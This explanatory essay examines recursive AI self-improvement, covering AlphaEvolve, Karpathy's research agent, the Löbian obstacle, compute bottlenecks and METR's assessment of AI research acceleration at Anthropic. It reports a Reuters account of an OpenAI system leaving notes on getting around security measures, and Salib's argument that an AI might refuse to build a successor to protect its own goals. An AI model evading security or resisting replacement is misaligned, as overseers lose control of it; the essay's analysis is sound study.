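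That last result is a feedback loop, because Gemini helped to speed up Gemini's training, but the loop is very weak so far. If each new generation cut training time by another 1 per cent, halving it would take 69 generations. The labour saved may matter more, since AlphaEvolve took days to do the sort of work that had taken engineers weeks. AlphaEvolve also simplified a circuit in one of Google's AI chips, called TPUs. A year later, Google DeepMind (2026) quoted its chief scientist, Jeff Dean, on "TPU brains helping design next-generation TPU bodies".

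People still decide what AlphaEvolve should improve. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes how a programmer has to provide instructions, some starting code and the evaluator. Specifying the task can be the hard part. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts using the system for mathematical discovery spent many months working out which constraints and rewards would lead it to valid solutions.

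In March 2026 Andrej Karpathy showed that such a loop needs only a simple setup. His agent could edit a single file of training code for a small language model. It made a change, trained the model for a fixed time, checked one score and decided what to try next. *The Karpathy Loop* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the agent ran 700 experiments in two days and found 20 improvements. Together, these made a somewhat larger model train 11 per cent faster. Critics said this was little more than AutoML, the automated search that Lambert remembers as a disappointment. Karpathy replied that his agent was far more powerful than the older methods because it could write any code, learn from earlier experiments and look things up on the internet.

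The agent was training a different, much simpler model rather than improving itself, so it was no better at research after 700 experiments than before the first. Karpathy expects every leading laboratory to apply the method to its own models, which would let improvements to the model feed back into the agent. He called this "just engineering", but his training program had only 630 lines, and a leading company's is vastly bigger. The gains may also be less reliable than they look. The newsletter writer adlrocha notes in *Auto-research* that some improvements from one session didn't hold up in the next, which is to be expected when the best are picked from hundreds of noisy results.

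### Trusting a successor

An AI that builds a successor has to decide whether the successor is safe to switch on. A machine that requires proof of safety faces a surprising obstacle. Suppose a machine acts only when it has proved that the action is safe, and it is trying to hand over to a faster machine that follows the same rule. It would try to argue that the successor will act only on proofs, that whatever the successor proves is true, and that the successor's actions will therefore be safe.

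The machine can't prove the middle step. In 1955 the logician Martin Löb showed that if a formal system like this can prove "if there is a proof of P, then P is true", it can already prove P. A system that could prove this about every statement could therefore prove every statement, even false ones. So a consistent machine can't prove that its rules of proof are always reliable, whether it or a successor uses them. It can approve a successor with weaker rules, but that successor could approve only one with still weaker rules, and so on.

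Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described this "Löbian obstacle" in 2013. It is a real problem for designs like Schmidhuber's, but it rules out only a certain kind of certainty, and progress is possible without that. Scientists, for example, trust their students without proof that the students always reason correctly. Zhang, Yuan and Zhang avoid the obstacle similarly, by requiring only approximate trust over a limited period.

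AI companies rely on tests, which can miss rare faults. A successor that passes 10,000 independent tests could still fail about three times in every 10,000, and more often in situations unlike the tests. That may be acceptable for a coding tool, but it is more worrying for a system that will design the next one, because a fault the tests miss can be passed on to later systems.

An AI might also prefer not to have a successor. Many people fear that a more capable AI could have goals that conflict with ours and the power to pursue them. In *AI Will Not Want to Self-Improve* (2024), the legal scholar Peter Salib argues that an AI would face the same risk if it built something more capable than itself. If it cared about its own goals and didn't know how to pass them on reliably, it would have good reason to stay as it was. Good made a similar suggestion about a selfish machine in 1962.

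The argument applies only to an AI that has lasting goals, doubts that it can pass them on, and is able to refuse the work. An AI might pass its goals to a slightly altered copy of itself more easily than people can give theirs to a machine. Even an AI that doubted it could do this might go ahead because it expected a rival to. At present, the company developing the AI decides whether to train the next model, and can give the work to another system if one refuses.

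A little evidence points the other way. *Is It Really Possible That AI Will Soon Go “Foom”?* (Schlak, 2026), an article for the German magazine *Der Spiegel*, cites a Reuters report that an OpenAI system had left notes on how future versions could get around the company's security measures. If the report is accurate, that system behaved as though later versions were allies, not rivals. But one incident is weak evidence of what a more capable AI would do, and leaving notes for a successor is much easier than deciding to build one.

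### A threshold of self-reference

Zhang, Yuan and Zhang argue that a system can't keep improving itself unless it has a sufficiently complete description of itself. They take the idea from von Neumann, who in the late 1940s asked how a machine could build another at least as complex as itself. He thought that machines below a critical size could make only simpler ones, while those above it could produce ever more complex descendants. His self-copying machine carried a blueprint of itself, which it used as instructions for building its offspring and also copied to pass on to them.

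For the software version, the paper uses a theorem that Stephen Kleene proved in 1938. It states that for any procedure *f* that always finishes and turns one program into another, some program *e* behaves exactly like *f*(*e*), as if it had access to its own code. If *f* simulates a program for a limited number of steps, scores the result and writes an altered version, the theorem implies that some program simulates, scores and alters itself.

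Zhang, Yuan and Zhang prove that a program built this way can reach any other program through a finite series of edits. They also prove a converse, that a finite, self-contained program with complete control over its own modification must include a working body, a description of that body and something that can read the description. On this basis they conjecture that no system can keep up recursive self-modification without such a structure, which they call the "introspection threshold". They see no evidence that present language models have crossed it. A model has far too many weights to fit in the text it can read at once, and nobody has shown that deployed models can inspect and control their weights.

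The mathematics is sound, but whether it applies to AI depends mostly on the words "self-contained" and "complete". An AI at a research company isn't self-contained, because the training code, the test results and the computers are all outside the model. It also doesn't need complete control, because a loop could compound by improving the same few parts repeatedly, even if it could never alter the rest. According to the paper, crossing the threshold wouldn't guarantee better performance, so the result doesn't settle the question of returns.

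An AI can avoid most of the difficulty by building a successor instead of editing itself. It then needs a description of how to make a model, and the training code, which it can read, provides one. It doesn't need a description of its own weights, because training produces new ones. In von Neumann's terms, the training code and data are the blueprint. Human engineers have worked from that blueprint for years without understanding the weights of any model they made, and each generation has still been more capable than the last.

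In *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (2026), the computer scientist Conitzer describes trying a small version of AI self-improvement as an ordinary user. He asked an AI to train the largest language model it could in its computing environment and gave it no details. It trained one from scratch without further help. When he asked for improvements, it tried and tested many, apparently with some success. The new model was far weaker than the AI that made it, which is unsurprising with so little computing power. Conitzer considers it unclear whether an AI could build a significantly more capable successor on its own.

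The computer scientist Zitong Yang, who wrote his doctoral thesis on self-improving AI, thinks AI lacks judgement rather than self-knowledge. He told *Der Spiegel* in June 2026 that people still chose which part of the code an AI should improve, and that "the real gap on the way to autonomous systems is verification". A system that can't tell whether its last change was good may stop after one turn of the loop, even if it reads its own code well. Jeff Clune, one of the Darwin Gödel Machine's designers, thinks solutions to all the obstacles exist and only need refining. According to Schlak, Clune's own company has raised more than $650 million to build self-improving AI, and he puts the chance of having it at about 10 per cent within two years and 50 per cent within five.

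## Whether computing power and experiments would hold the loop back

A researcher who thinks a thousand times faster still has to wait for her experiments, and if her laboratory has chips for only ten training runs at a time, ten thousand copies of her have to share them. The human comparison multiplies the researcher but not her equipment, so this limit is easy to miss. Anthropic includes the condition "given enough compute" when it describes the trend towards an AI that builds its own successor.

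Copies of an AI also need chips to run on, so they compete with their own experiments for computing power. Companies already use most of their research computing to find out what works. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that the final runs behind released models took 9.6 per cent of OpenAI's research and development compute spending in 2024. At two smaller Chinese companies, Z.ai and MiniMax, the shares were 12.3 and 22.6 per cent. The rest paid for experiments, synthetic training data and unreleased models. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* (2025) predicts that a leading company with automated research would use only 5 to 10 per cent of its compute to run the AI researchers and about 35 per cent for their experiments.

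### How far labour can go without more chips

Economists use a production function to describe how inputs combine. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu put a standard one into Jones's equation, in the place where research labour stood alone:

*F* = [*a* × *K*^*ρ* + (1 − *a*) × *L*^*ρ*]^(1/*ρ*)

- *F* is effective research effort.
- *K* is the compute available for experiments.
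- *L* is research labour, from people or AIs.
- *a* is the weight on compute, between 0 and 1.
- *ρ* (rho) sets how easily one input can replace the other.

The elasticity of substitution, *σ* (sigma), equals 1/(1 − *ρ*). If wages rise by 1 per cent relative to the price of compute, a company that wants its research done as cheaply as possible will use *σ* per cent more compute per worker.

If the two inputs have equal weight and *σ* is 0.5, then *ρ* is −1 and the formula simplifies to *F* = 2*KL*/(*K* + *L*). A laboratory with one unit of each input has an effort of 1. With nine units of labour and the same compute, effort rises to 1.8, and with 99 units it rises to 1.98, but no amount of labour raises it to 2. Amdahl's law gives the same limit for a job that is half thinking and half experiments if only the thinking gets faster.

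The ceiling depends heavily on *σ*. With equal weights and fixed compute, research effort grows as follows:

| Labour multiplied by | *σ* = 0.5 | *σ* = 0.83 | *σ* = 1 | *σ* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.8 | 2.8 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| 100 | 2.0 | 6.0 | 10 | 30 |
| 1,000 | 2.0 | 10 | 32 | 266 |
| 1,000,000 | 2.0 | 24 | 1,000 | 250,500 |
| Ceiling | 2 | 32 | none | none |

If *σ* is above 1, labour can stand in for compute and effort grows without limit, so the loop can compound if *λ* is larger than *β*, the condition from Jones's equation. If *σ* is exactly 1, *λ* times labour's share has to exceed *β*, which is a stricter condition. If *σ* is below 1, effort eventually stops growing while ideas keep getting harder to find, so progress slows. Whitfill and Wu point out that the loop could then explode only if each discovery made the next one easier, in which case a fixed team of humans could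 set off an explosion too. They find that implausible.

The table keeps the compute for experiments fixed, but an AI company can reassign its chips. Suppose it starts with half its chips running AI researchers and half running experiments, and *σ* is 0.5. As the researchers need less compute, the company can give nearly all its chips to experiments, which raises its maximum gain from twofold to fourfold.

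Human work can impose a similar limit. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models research as many tasks that can't easily replace one another, some of which only people can do. Better technology gets more AI work out of each chip and shrinks the share of tasks that need a person. If that share stopped shrinking, the remaining human work would hold back research even with unlimited AI labour. The paper leaves a full account of compute's roles in research to later work.

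### Opposite answers from the same four companies

For a long time nobody had an estimate of *σ* for AI research, so sceptics used one from another field. Researchers at Epoch AI pointed to a figure of 0.7 for American manufacturing, though manufacturing isn't much like AI research. A *σ* of 0.7 would limit AI progress to five or six times its present speed, however many researchers a company added.

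Whitfill and Wu tried to measure *σ* directly, using records from 2014 to 2024 to see how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek responded to prices. The price of compute fell a great deal relative to wages, and the companies put a growing share of their budgets into compute. If compute were useless without more people to direct it, the share going to people should have grown instead. On this measure *σ* is 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34, so labour and compute replace each other easily.

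The result reverses when the measure is the number of experiments close to the size of the company's largest models, instead of raw compute. Chips got cheaper, but models grew faster than the price of computing fell. If the price of a calculation halves while the largest model needs four times as many calculations, a full-sized experiment costs twice as much. Companies spent more on these experiments as they became more expensive, as they would if they couldn't do without them. The estimate of *σ* falls to −0.10, with a standard error of 0.18. A negative value makes no sense in the theory, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero. At zero, extra researchers would add nothing unless the company could also run more of these experiments.

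Whitfill and Wu note that if raw compute were the right measure, accounting for model size shouldn't have changed the answer. That is some evidence for the bottleneck. But they had only 27 observations, and their staff numbers mixed researchers with everyone else. To estimate research compute, they applied a ratio from a press report, which said OpenAI had spent a third as much on research as on training in 2024, to every company in every year. Using the wrong ratio wouldn't matter if the true ratio stayed the same, but if it changed, the estimate based on experiments could be badly wrong. Cunningham and colleagues call the findings inconclusive and say it is still unclear whether research needs more experimental compute as models grow, the assumption that separates the two estimates.

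A later calculation in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* takes the middle case, in which *σ* is 1. Ho and Whitfill used figures for OpenAI after the release of ChatGPT in late 2022. Each year, compute grew about 3.7-fold, staff about 2.3-fold and, by an outside estimate, algorithmic efficiency threefold. Roughly two-thirds of research spending went on compute. Weighting the inputs by their share of spending gives a *λ*/*β* of about 0.96. If the stock of chips is fixed, however, only the labour part of research effort can grow, so the return that matters for the loop is a third of 0.96, or about 0.32. The same correction brings all their estimates below 1.

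Even if efficiency had grown tenfold a year, as Ho more recently guessed, the corrected return would be only about 0.67. But the two-thirds share is also a guess, and it measures a company's influence on research only if the company divides its money sensibly. Ho and Whitfill would prefer to randomly assign researchers different compute budgets and compare how much each group discovers.

### What past progress owed to bigger machines

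Compute may also be holding back the discoveries themselves. Ho and others estimated in 2024 that language-model training became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, tried to identify the inventions responsible. They took a small modern transformer, removed its improvements and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same accuracy. Together, the changes they tested gave less than a tenfold gain, even compared with the LSTM, the leading design for language before the transformer. The total was still below a hundredfold when they added published estimates for improvements they couldn't test.

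Gundlach and colleagues found most of the missing gain when they compared designs at different sizes. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach one level of accuracy, and 29 times as much to reach a higher level, which takes larger training runs. Extending this trend to the training runs of 2023, they attribute a 352-fold gain to the early transformer and a further 3.7-fold gain to a better balance between model size and training data. Smaller improvements bring the total to 3,360-fold. The transformer and the better balance account for 88 per cent of that total on a logarithmic scale.

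A few inventions may therefore have looked like a steady stream of progress because companies kept using them on larger machines. For example, suppose developers add the same component to ever larger transformers, and it always doubles their efficiency. Efficiency appears to grow by about 63 per cent a year when compared with an LSTM, but doesn't grow at all when compared with an ordinary transformer. If companies stopped buying more compute, much of what has counted as algorithmic progress could stop too, and a loop running on a fixed stock of chips would start from a lower rate of progress than most forecasts assume.

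Those numbers are extrapolated from scaling experiments whose largest transformer had about 29 million parameters (weights), thousands of times fewer than a leading model. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (February 2026), Anson Ho objects that the extrapolation covers about five orders of magnitude of compute. The study behind the numbers also stops at 2023, before reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering. Ho still thinks the dependence on scale makes an intelligence explosion less likely, because gains that came from larger machines were counted as researchers' work in earlier models of the loop.

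Cunningham and colleagues accept that past algorithms have favoured large scale, and give an extreme example. Suppose capability is min(*A*, *T*) × *T*, where *A* is the quality of the algorithms, *T* is training compute, and "min" means whichever is smaller. If *T* is 100, raising *A* from 50 to 100 doubles capability from 5,000 to 10,000. Raising *A* again to 200 adds nothing until training compute also increases.

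They also suggest a less pessimistic explanation. Companies expected to have more compute every year, so they looked for methods that would work well at large scale. A company with a fixed stock of chips, or an AI told to improve itself with the same limit, would look for methods that get more out of small training runs, as university laboratories do now. Nobody knows how many such methods remain. Ho suspects they are hard to find, since people would otherwise have found them already.

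### Ways round the bottleneck

Tom Davidson gave the fullest reply to the compute objection in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). He had been told that economists' estimates of *ρ* range from −1.2 to −0.15, which would put the ceiling between about 2 and 100 times the present speed. He thinks a ceiling below 10 times is implausible, because a company with unlimited skilled labour could improve every part of its software, design better experiments, run smaller ones and stop the failures early. Choosing experiments well could help a lot, and researchers have begun to measure how well AI systems choose them.

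Davidson's preferred range for *ρ* is −0.2 to 0, so his ceiling would be at least 32-fold. The table above shows why he expects little trouble at first. With ten times the labour, research effort rises 2.8-fold if *ρ* is −0.2 (*σ* = 0.83) and 3.2-fold if it is 0 (*σ* = 1). With a million times the labour, it rises 24-fold and a thousandfold respectively. But his range rests on his own judgement and conversations with AI researchers, and he acknowledges that a sceptic could accept a low ceiling.

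Davidson has better grounds for distrusting the borrowed estimates. They usually come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varies by about a factor of two, while an intelligence explosion would change it by many orders of magnitude. They also measure the effect of more workers, not cleverer or faster ones. Estimates over longer periods tend to find weaker bottlenecks, perhaps because firms learn to organise production around whatever they have plenty of. He thinks fast AI researchers might learn to do this in days or weeks.

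Better algorithms also reduce the compute each experiment needs, so the same chips can run more experiments, which in effect raises *K* in the production function without new hardware. *Modeling a constant compute automated AI R&D process* includes this effect by letting new ideas raise both the researchers' effectiveness and the effective supply of compute. But the number of full-sized experiments doesn't rise if the company uses the freed compute to build larger models, and each run still takes a minimum time however little compute it needs.

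Small experiments help only if their results carry over to large models. Josephson's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* treats whether they do as a central point of disagreement about whether software alone could produce an explosion. Ho quotes Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, on software ideas that "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". Rejecting ideas that look weak at small scale but work well at large scale may do more harm. The transformer's advantage grew with size, so researchers who tested only small models would have underestimated it, and researchers may be discarding similar ideas today.

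Davidson replies that algorithmic progress didn't slow down over a decade in which the number of near-frontier experiments the world could run fell. The number fell because training runs grew much faster than the total supply of AI chips. This is good evidence against an elasticity of zero, but weaker evidence that compute doesn't matter much, because the companies were hiring quickly at the same time and, if Gundlach and colleagues are right, much of the measured progress came from the growing training runs.

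Davidson argues, only as a point about the mathematical limit, that enough thinking could in principle replace experiments altogether, since AIs could work through a neural network's arithmetic in their own reasoning. In practice, that would take far more chips than running the experiment directly. He is more hopeful about methods that need few large experiments, such as better scaffolds. An obstacle to one method wouldn't stop progress if another still worked.

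A recent test suggests that extra thinking can also stop producing useful ideas. Cunningham and colleagues describe METR's work on NanoGPT, a small language model that people compete to train as quickly as possible. An AI agent found the first speed-ups cheaply, but its progress levelled off after a few thousand dollars had been spent on thinking and experiments. Human labour cost about $2,500 for each 1 per cent of speed-up, and its returns fell much more slowly. The agent's results come from a single run on a task that people had already worked on heavily.

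Davidson and Ho disagree more about how strong the bottleneck is than about the outcome. Davidson gives a 10 to 40 per cent chance of at least a 100,000-fold rise in effective training compute within a year, without new hardware. Ho expects strong bottlenecks but still gives about a 15 per cent chance of software progress on that scale.

### Running short of data

Some of the progress people credit to algorithms probably came from better training data. DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years after GPT-2. If efficiency improved tenfold a year, it should be about a million times more efficient, yet Ho finds the two models' designs too similar to explain such a gap. Developers now filter their data carefully, generate much of it with other models, and pay for automatically scored practice tasks.

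An early example is DistilBERT, a language model that learned by imitating a larger one called BERT. It kept 97 per cent of BERT's ability with about 3 per cent of the training compute. However, someone had to train BERT first. Copying a stronger model reduces the compute needed to reproduce existing abilities, but it can't by itself take the leading company beyond its best existing model.

If progress depends on data, a loop could get round the shortage of training compute by producing better data, though data could also become a bottleneck. Cunningham and colleagues think better filtering brings a one-time gain. They are more hopeful about practice tasks, because developers are only beginning to learn how to build them and AI systems could help. But developers can't collect records of how a new drug affected patients, or of which research programmes succeeded after five years, until those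 events have happened.

### More chips, more slowly

The objection about fixed compute applies most strongly to a loop that runs on software alone. The slower loops through chip design and chip production would supply more computing power, but AI would have to speed up work at several companies. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* lists Nvidia, which designs chips; TSMC, which manufactures them; and ASML, which makes the machines TSMC uses.

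For now, spending is increasing the supply of compute faster than either hardware loop could. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*, OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to compute in 2026, roughly three times its 2025 budget. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists an October 2026 finding that new global AI computing capacity is doubling every nine months. That growth would relieve much of the bottleneck, but the money for it comes from outside the loop, so acceleration that depends on it is not self-sustaining unless AI earns the money.

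Leading companies have also grown by taking a larger share of the world's chips, which can't go on indefinitely. Training runs have grown four- to fivefold a year since 2010. If they keep growing 4.5-fold a year while the world's capacity grows 2.5-fold, a company whose largest run occupies 1 per cent of that capacity would need all of it in about eight years. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* concludes that continued scaling would require the total supply to grow faster. Capital spending on AI is already approaching $1 trillion a year, so faster growth in supply would require dramatic changes in the economy.

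Electricity and land also limit the supply of computing power, and cleverer AI researchers can do little about either. Cunningham and colleagues report that local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026. Over three years, developers cancelled projects worth $85 billion.

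## Whether AI is already speeding up AI research

AI companies hire more people and buy more chips every year, so progress could speed up even if AI weren't doing more of the research. To measure AI's contribution, we would need to know how fast progress would have been without it, which nobody can observe. Most of the public evidence is about Anthropic, which has published figures on its own work and let outsiders examine some of its records.

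### Anthropic's own figures

By May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80 per cent of the code merged into Anthropic's shared codebase, up from the low single digits before the company released its programming agent, Claude Code, in February 2025. Anthropic also reports that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The daily amount per engineer had stayed the same for the four years before 2025.

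AI almost certainly caused the increase in code, but the value of the extra code is much less clear. Anthropic itself calls the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity. Some of the code does jobs that nobody would have done otherwise. In April 2026, for example, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors a thousandfold, and the engineer in charge guessed that a person would have needed four years to do the same. Anthropic almost certainly wouldn't have paid someone to spend four years on this, so the fixes didn't save it four years of work.

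Even so, eight times as much code could mean a large gain. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, argues that if the new code is as good as the old, standard economic models all imply that coding agents have more than doubled what each Anthropic researcher gets done. For example, if research output depends on code with an elasticity of one-third and the researcher's other work stays the same, eight times the code doubles output, because the cube root of eight is two. Others at METR disagree with Kwa, and equal quality is a strong assumption. In March 2026, METR reported in *Notes*, a collection of its less polished work, that the software's maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written SWE-bench solutions that passed the tests. Many of Anthropic's staff think that Claude's code was worse than human code in late 2025 and had roughly caught up by the following spring.

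Anthropic also asks each new model to make a program that trains a small AI run as fast as possible. Claude Opus 4 made it about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. The results are good evidence that models have become much better at improving code when a program can score the result. But the speedups are a poor guide to how much faster a company can train its real models because, as Anthropic points out, the gain depends on how inefficient the starting code is. Google's engineers had already tuned the code that trains Gemini, and AlphaEvolve cut the training time by only 1 per cent.

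Anthropic sells Claude to programmers, so it benefits if people believe these figures. But it also has a reason to be cautious about them, because its safety policy treats AI doubling the pace of progress as a risk threshold.

### Why people misjudge their own speed

In March 2026 Anthropic asked 130 of its research staff how much they produced with Mythos Preview compared with no AI. The median answer was about four times as much. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower, partly because people may not have thought carefully about the question.

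Such estimates can be far off, as METR found in a trial in early 2025. Sixteen experienced programmers worked on 246 real tasks in open-source projects they knew well, and METR decided at random whether they could use AI on each task. The programmers expected AI to cut the time they needed by 24 per cent, and after the trial they believed it had cut it by 20 per cent, but they took 19 per cent longer with AI than without it.

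The slowdown is out of date, because those programmers used models from early 2025 that were far weaker than today's. The gap between what they believed and what happened is still relevant, because it is hard to judge how much time an AI saves. Users have to remember how long they spent writing instructions, waiting and checking the answer, then guess how long the work would have taken without the AI. Estimating the gain in output is even harder, since they also have to decide how much the extra output matters.

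METR tried to repeat the trial with newer tools but had difficulty finding people for the comparison. Conffab's *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* quotes METR's explanation that many more developers declined to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. If these are the people AI helps most, the trial will underestimate its benefit. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which changed who signed up, and it couldn't reliably measure the time of people who ran several agents at once. METR therefore considers the new data an unreliable guide to how much AI helps.

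Companies keep using surveys because they are easy to run. In a May 2026 review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) found that a staff survey provided little evidence about the level of risk, because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing, and because people are badly calibrated when they answer such questions. By October, Anthropic's employees said in informal emoji polls that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster on average.

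### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

One can check whether AI models are improving faster, instead of asking people how much faster they feel. METR staff did this at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, examining benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and AI use, and interviewing about fifteen employees. They published the results in November as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The team wasn't unanimous, as Brinsa (2026) reports in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, and it would not have been surprised if the rate were 1.3 or 3 times the earlier one.

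The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. The index estimates how hard each benchmark is, so it can compare models tested on different ones. According to the explainer *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, Anthropic's version covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Analysts look for acceleration by fitting one straight line to the scores before a chosen date and another to the scores after it, then dividing the second slope by the first.

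METR's ratio was 1.9, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. That interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Under different assumptions about the difficulty of the tasks, the ratio ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR thought most of the alternatives fitted the data about equally well. A ratio of 1.1 would mean almost no acceleration, so the benchmarks alone don't establish that progress has doubled.

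The ratio also depends on which models are included, and it was 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives METR's two possible explanations. The scores of Anthropic's older models may be too low, which would exaggerate its recent gains, or other companies may tune their models more closely to benchmarks. A slow spell at Anthropic before late 2025 would also make the later slope look steeper by comparison.

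METR relied on more than the index, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks. METR took no payment but accepted free use of Anthropic's models. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work. METR also acknowledges that it could lose future access to companies by criticising redactions. None of this is a strong reason to distrust METR's judgement, but outsiders can't check much of the evidence behind it.

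Anthropic's own view was similar. In August its public risk report put the speed-up at less than a factor of two, according to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026). Brinsa reports that the private version gave a central estimate just below two, and that Anthropic thought this more likely too high than too low but also called a higher figure plausible. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. In its separate *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the July models posed little risk of catastrophe but thought they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

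The result surprised some forecasters who had followed the subject closely. Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) that researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times during 2026.

### How much of the speed-up AI caused

METR is confident that Anthropic's training compute did not start growing faster, which rules that out as an explanation. It thinks causes other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025, when the pace first picked up. By October 2026, it thinks AI accounted for most of the acceleration, perhaps 80 per cent, though it describes that figure as very uncertain. If the pace is 1.9 times the old one, an 80 per cent share would make AI responsible for about 0.7 of the extra 0.9, and progress without AI would have been about 1.2 times as fast as before. Anthropic's staff disagreed about the cause, and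 one researcher thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

Training compute is also only part of the compute a company uses, and most of the rest goes on experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has good reason to buy them more compute. Using a model of Greenblatt's in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45, he calculates that AI's share of the acceleration falls below half.

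Suppose AI makes a company's researchers four times as productive, and the company also quadruples its research compute. In Greenblatt's model, software progress becomes four times as fast. Without the extra compute, it would become only 4^0.55, or about 2.1, times as fast. If the company bought the extra chips because AI had made them more useful, AI was a cause of the whole fourfold speedup. But only the 2.1-fold speedup counts towards self-sustaining acceleration, because the extra chips are an outside input.

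Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, uses similar reasoning to work out how much faster Anthropic's researchers must be. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but didn't take part in the assessment or see the unredacted version. Her estimate goes like this:

1. A model's capability depends on training compute and on better algorithms. If training compute grows no faster than before, algorithms have to improve about 2 to 3 times as fast for overall progress to double.
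2. Better algorithms come from labour and experiments, which she assumes are about equally important. If the compute for experiments grows no faster either, labour has to contribute the square of that increase, or about 4 to 9 times as much as before.
3. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner. After several months of this, the necessary increase may be about tenfold.

That is close to the twelvefold speed-up in the emoji polls, so the polls and METR's estimate are compatible. But the match only weakly supports either number, because the answer depends heavily on the assumptions. For example, if the company did expand its research compute, as Tadepalli expects, researchers could have doubled the pace with a much smaller increase in their own work.

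### OpenAI's falling loss

OpenAI's data appear to show a much sharper acceleration. In November 2026 its chief scientist published the company's record of pretraining loss in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. People often express this loss as perplexity. A model with a perplexity of four is as unsure of the next piece of text as someone choosing among four equally likely options.

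In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) analysed the figures with Cunningham for METR. The figures cover 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's own code, which the company had kept out of training. The logarithm of perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, roughly seven times as fast.

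In *gw's Shortform*, the pseudonymous forum user gw (2026) offers a more ordinary explanation. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, described a model called Spud, which dates from around the time of the break, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. The company may therefore have solved an old problem, applied a backlog of ideas worked out in the meantime, and trained larger models on the chips it had accumulated. gw doesn't insist that this explanation is right but thinks any other has to be more convincing. If it is right, the fall in loss should slow once OpenAI has used up the backlog.

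A better loss doesn't necessarily mean an equally better model. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's loss curve in reply and noted that loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the later training stage in which models learn to solve problems and write code. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR has found no matching break in two indexes of what models can do. Its researchers offer only a hypothesis, which is that models differ in how well they use a long output. Loss measures one small prediction at a time, but a model working on a hard problem may write thousands of words before it answers, so prediction and the use of long outputs could improve at different rates.

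OpenAI's curve is therefore good evidence that its pretraining improved unusually fast in 2026. It is much weaker evidence that AI caused the improvement, because the curve doesn't separate AI's contribution from the effects of new ideas, extra compute or people finally fixing a problem.

### Judgement about what to try

AI systems now write most of Anthropic's code and run many of its experiments, so the skill they are most likely to lack is research judgement, the ability to choose problems, decide which results to trust, and recognise a dead end. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of training a model, though Anthropic's researchers saw early signs that this might change.

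Anthropic tested part of this skill using 129 moments from real research sessions when a person had followed a direction that turned out badly. It showed a model only the work up to that point and asked for the next step. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how the session had ended, compared the model's suggestion with the person's choice. It picked Claude Opus 4.5's suggestion 51 per cent of the time and Mythos Preview's 64 per cent.

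The 64 per cent figure covers only moments when the researcher had gone wrong, so it doesn't mean that Mythos Preview has better judgement than Anthropic's researchers. At 127 other moments, when the researcher's next step had been a good one, the judge preferred the models' suggestions only about 20 per cent of the time. If researchers went wrong half the time, a model with these scores would have the better idea in about 42 per cent of cases. The improvement between models is more informative than either percentage, though the judge is itself a version of Claude and may share some of the models' preferences.

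TasteVal, a benchmark that Jaffe and Sherburn published in October 2026, compares AI with people more directly, on eight open-ended AI research tasks. The person or model being tested designs the experiments and interprets the results, while the same coding agent carries out the work for everyone. Claude Opus 5.5 used experimental compute 2.3 times as efficiently as the best of the 24 experts on each task. That efficiency has been doubling about every three months since December 2025.

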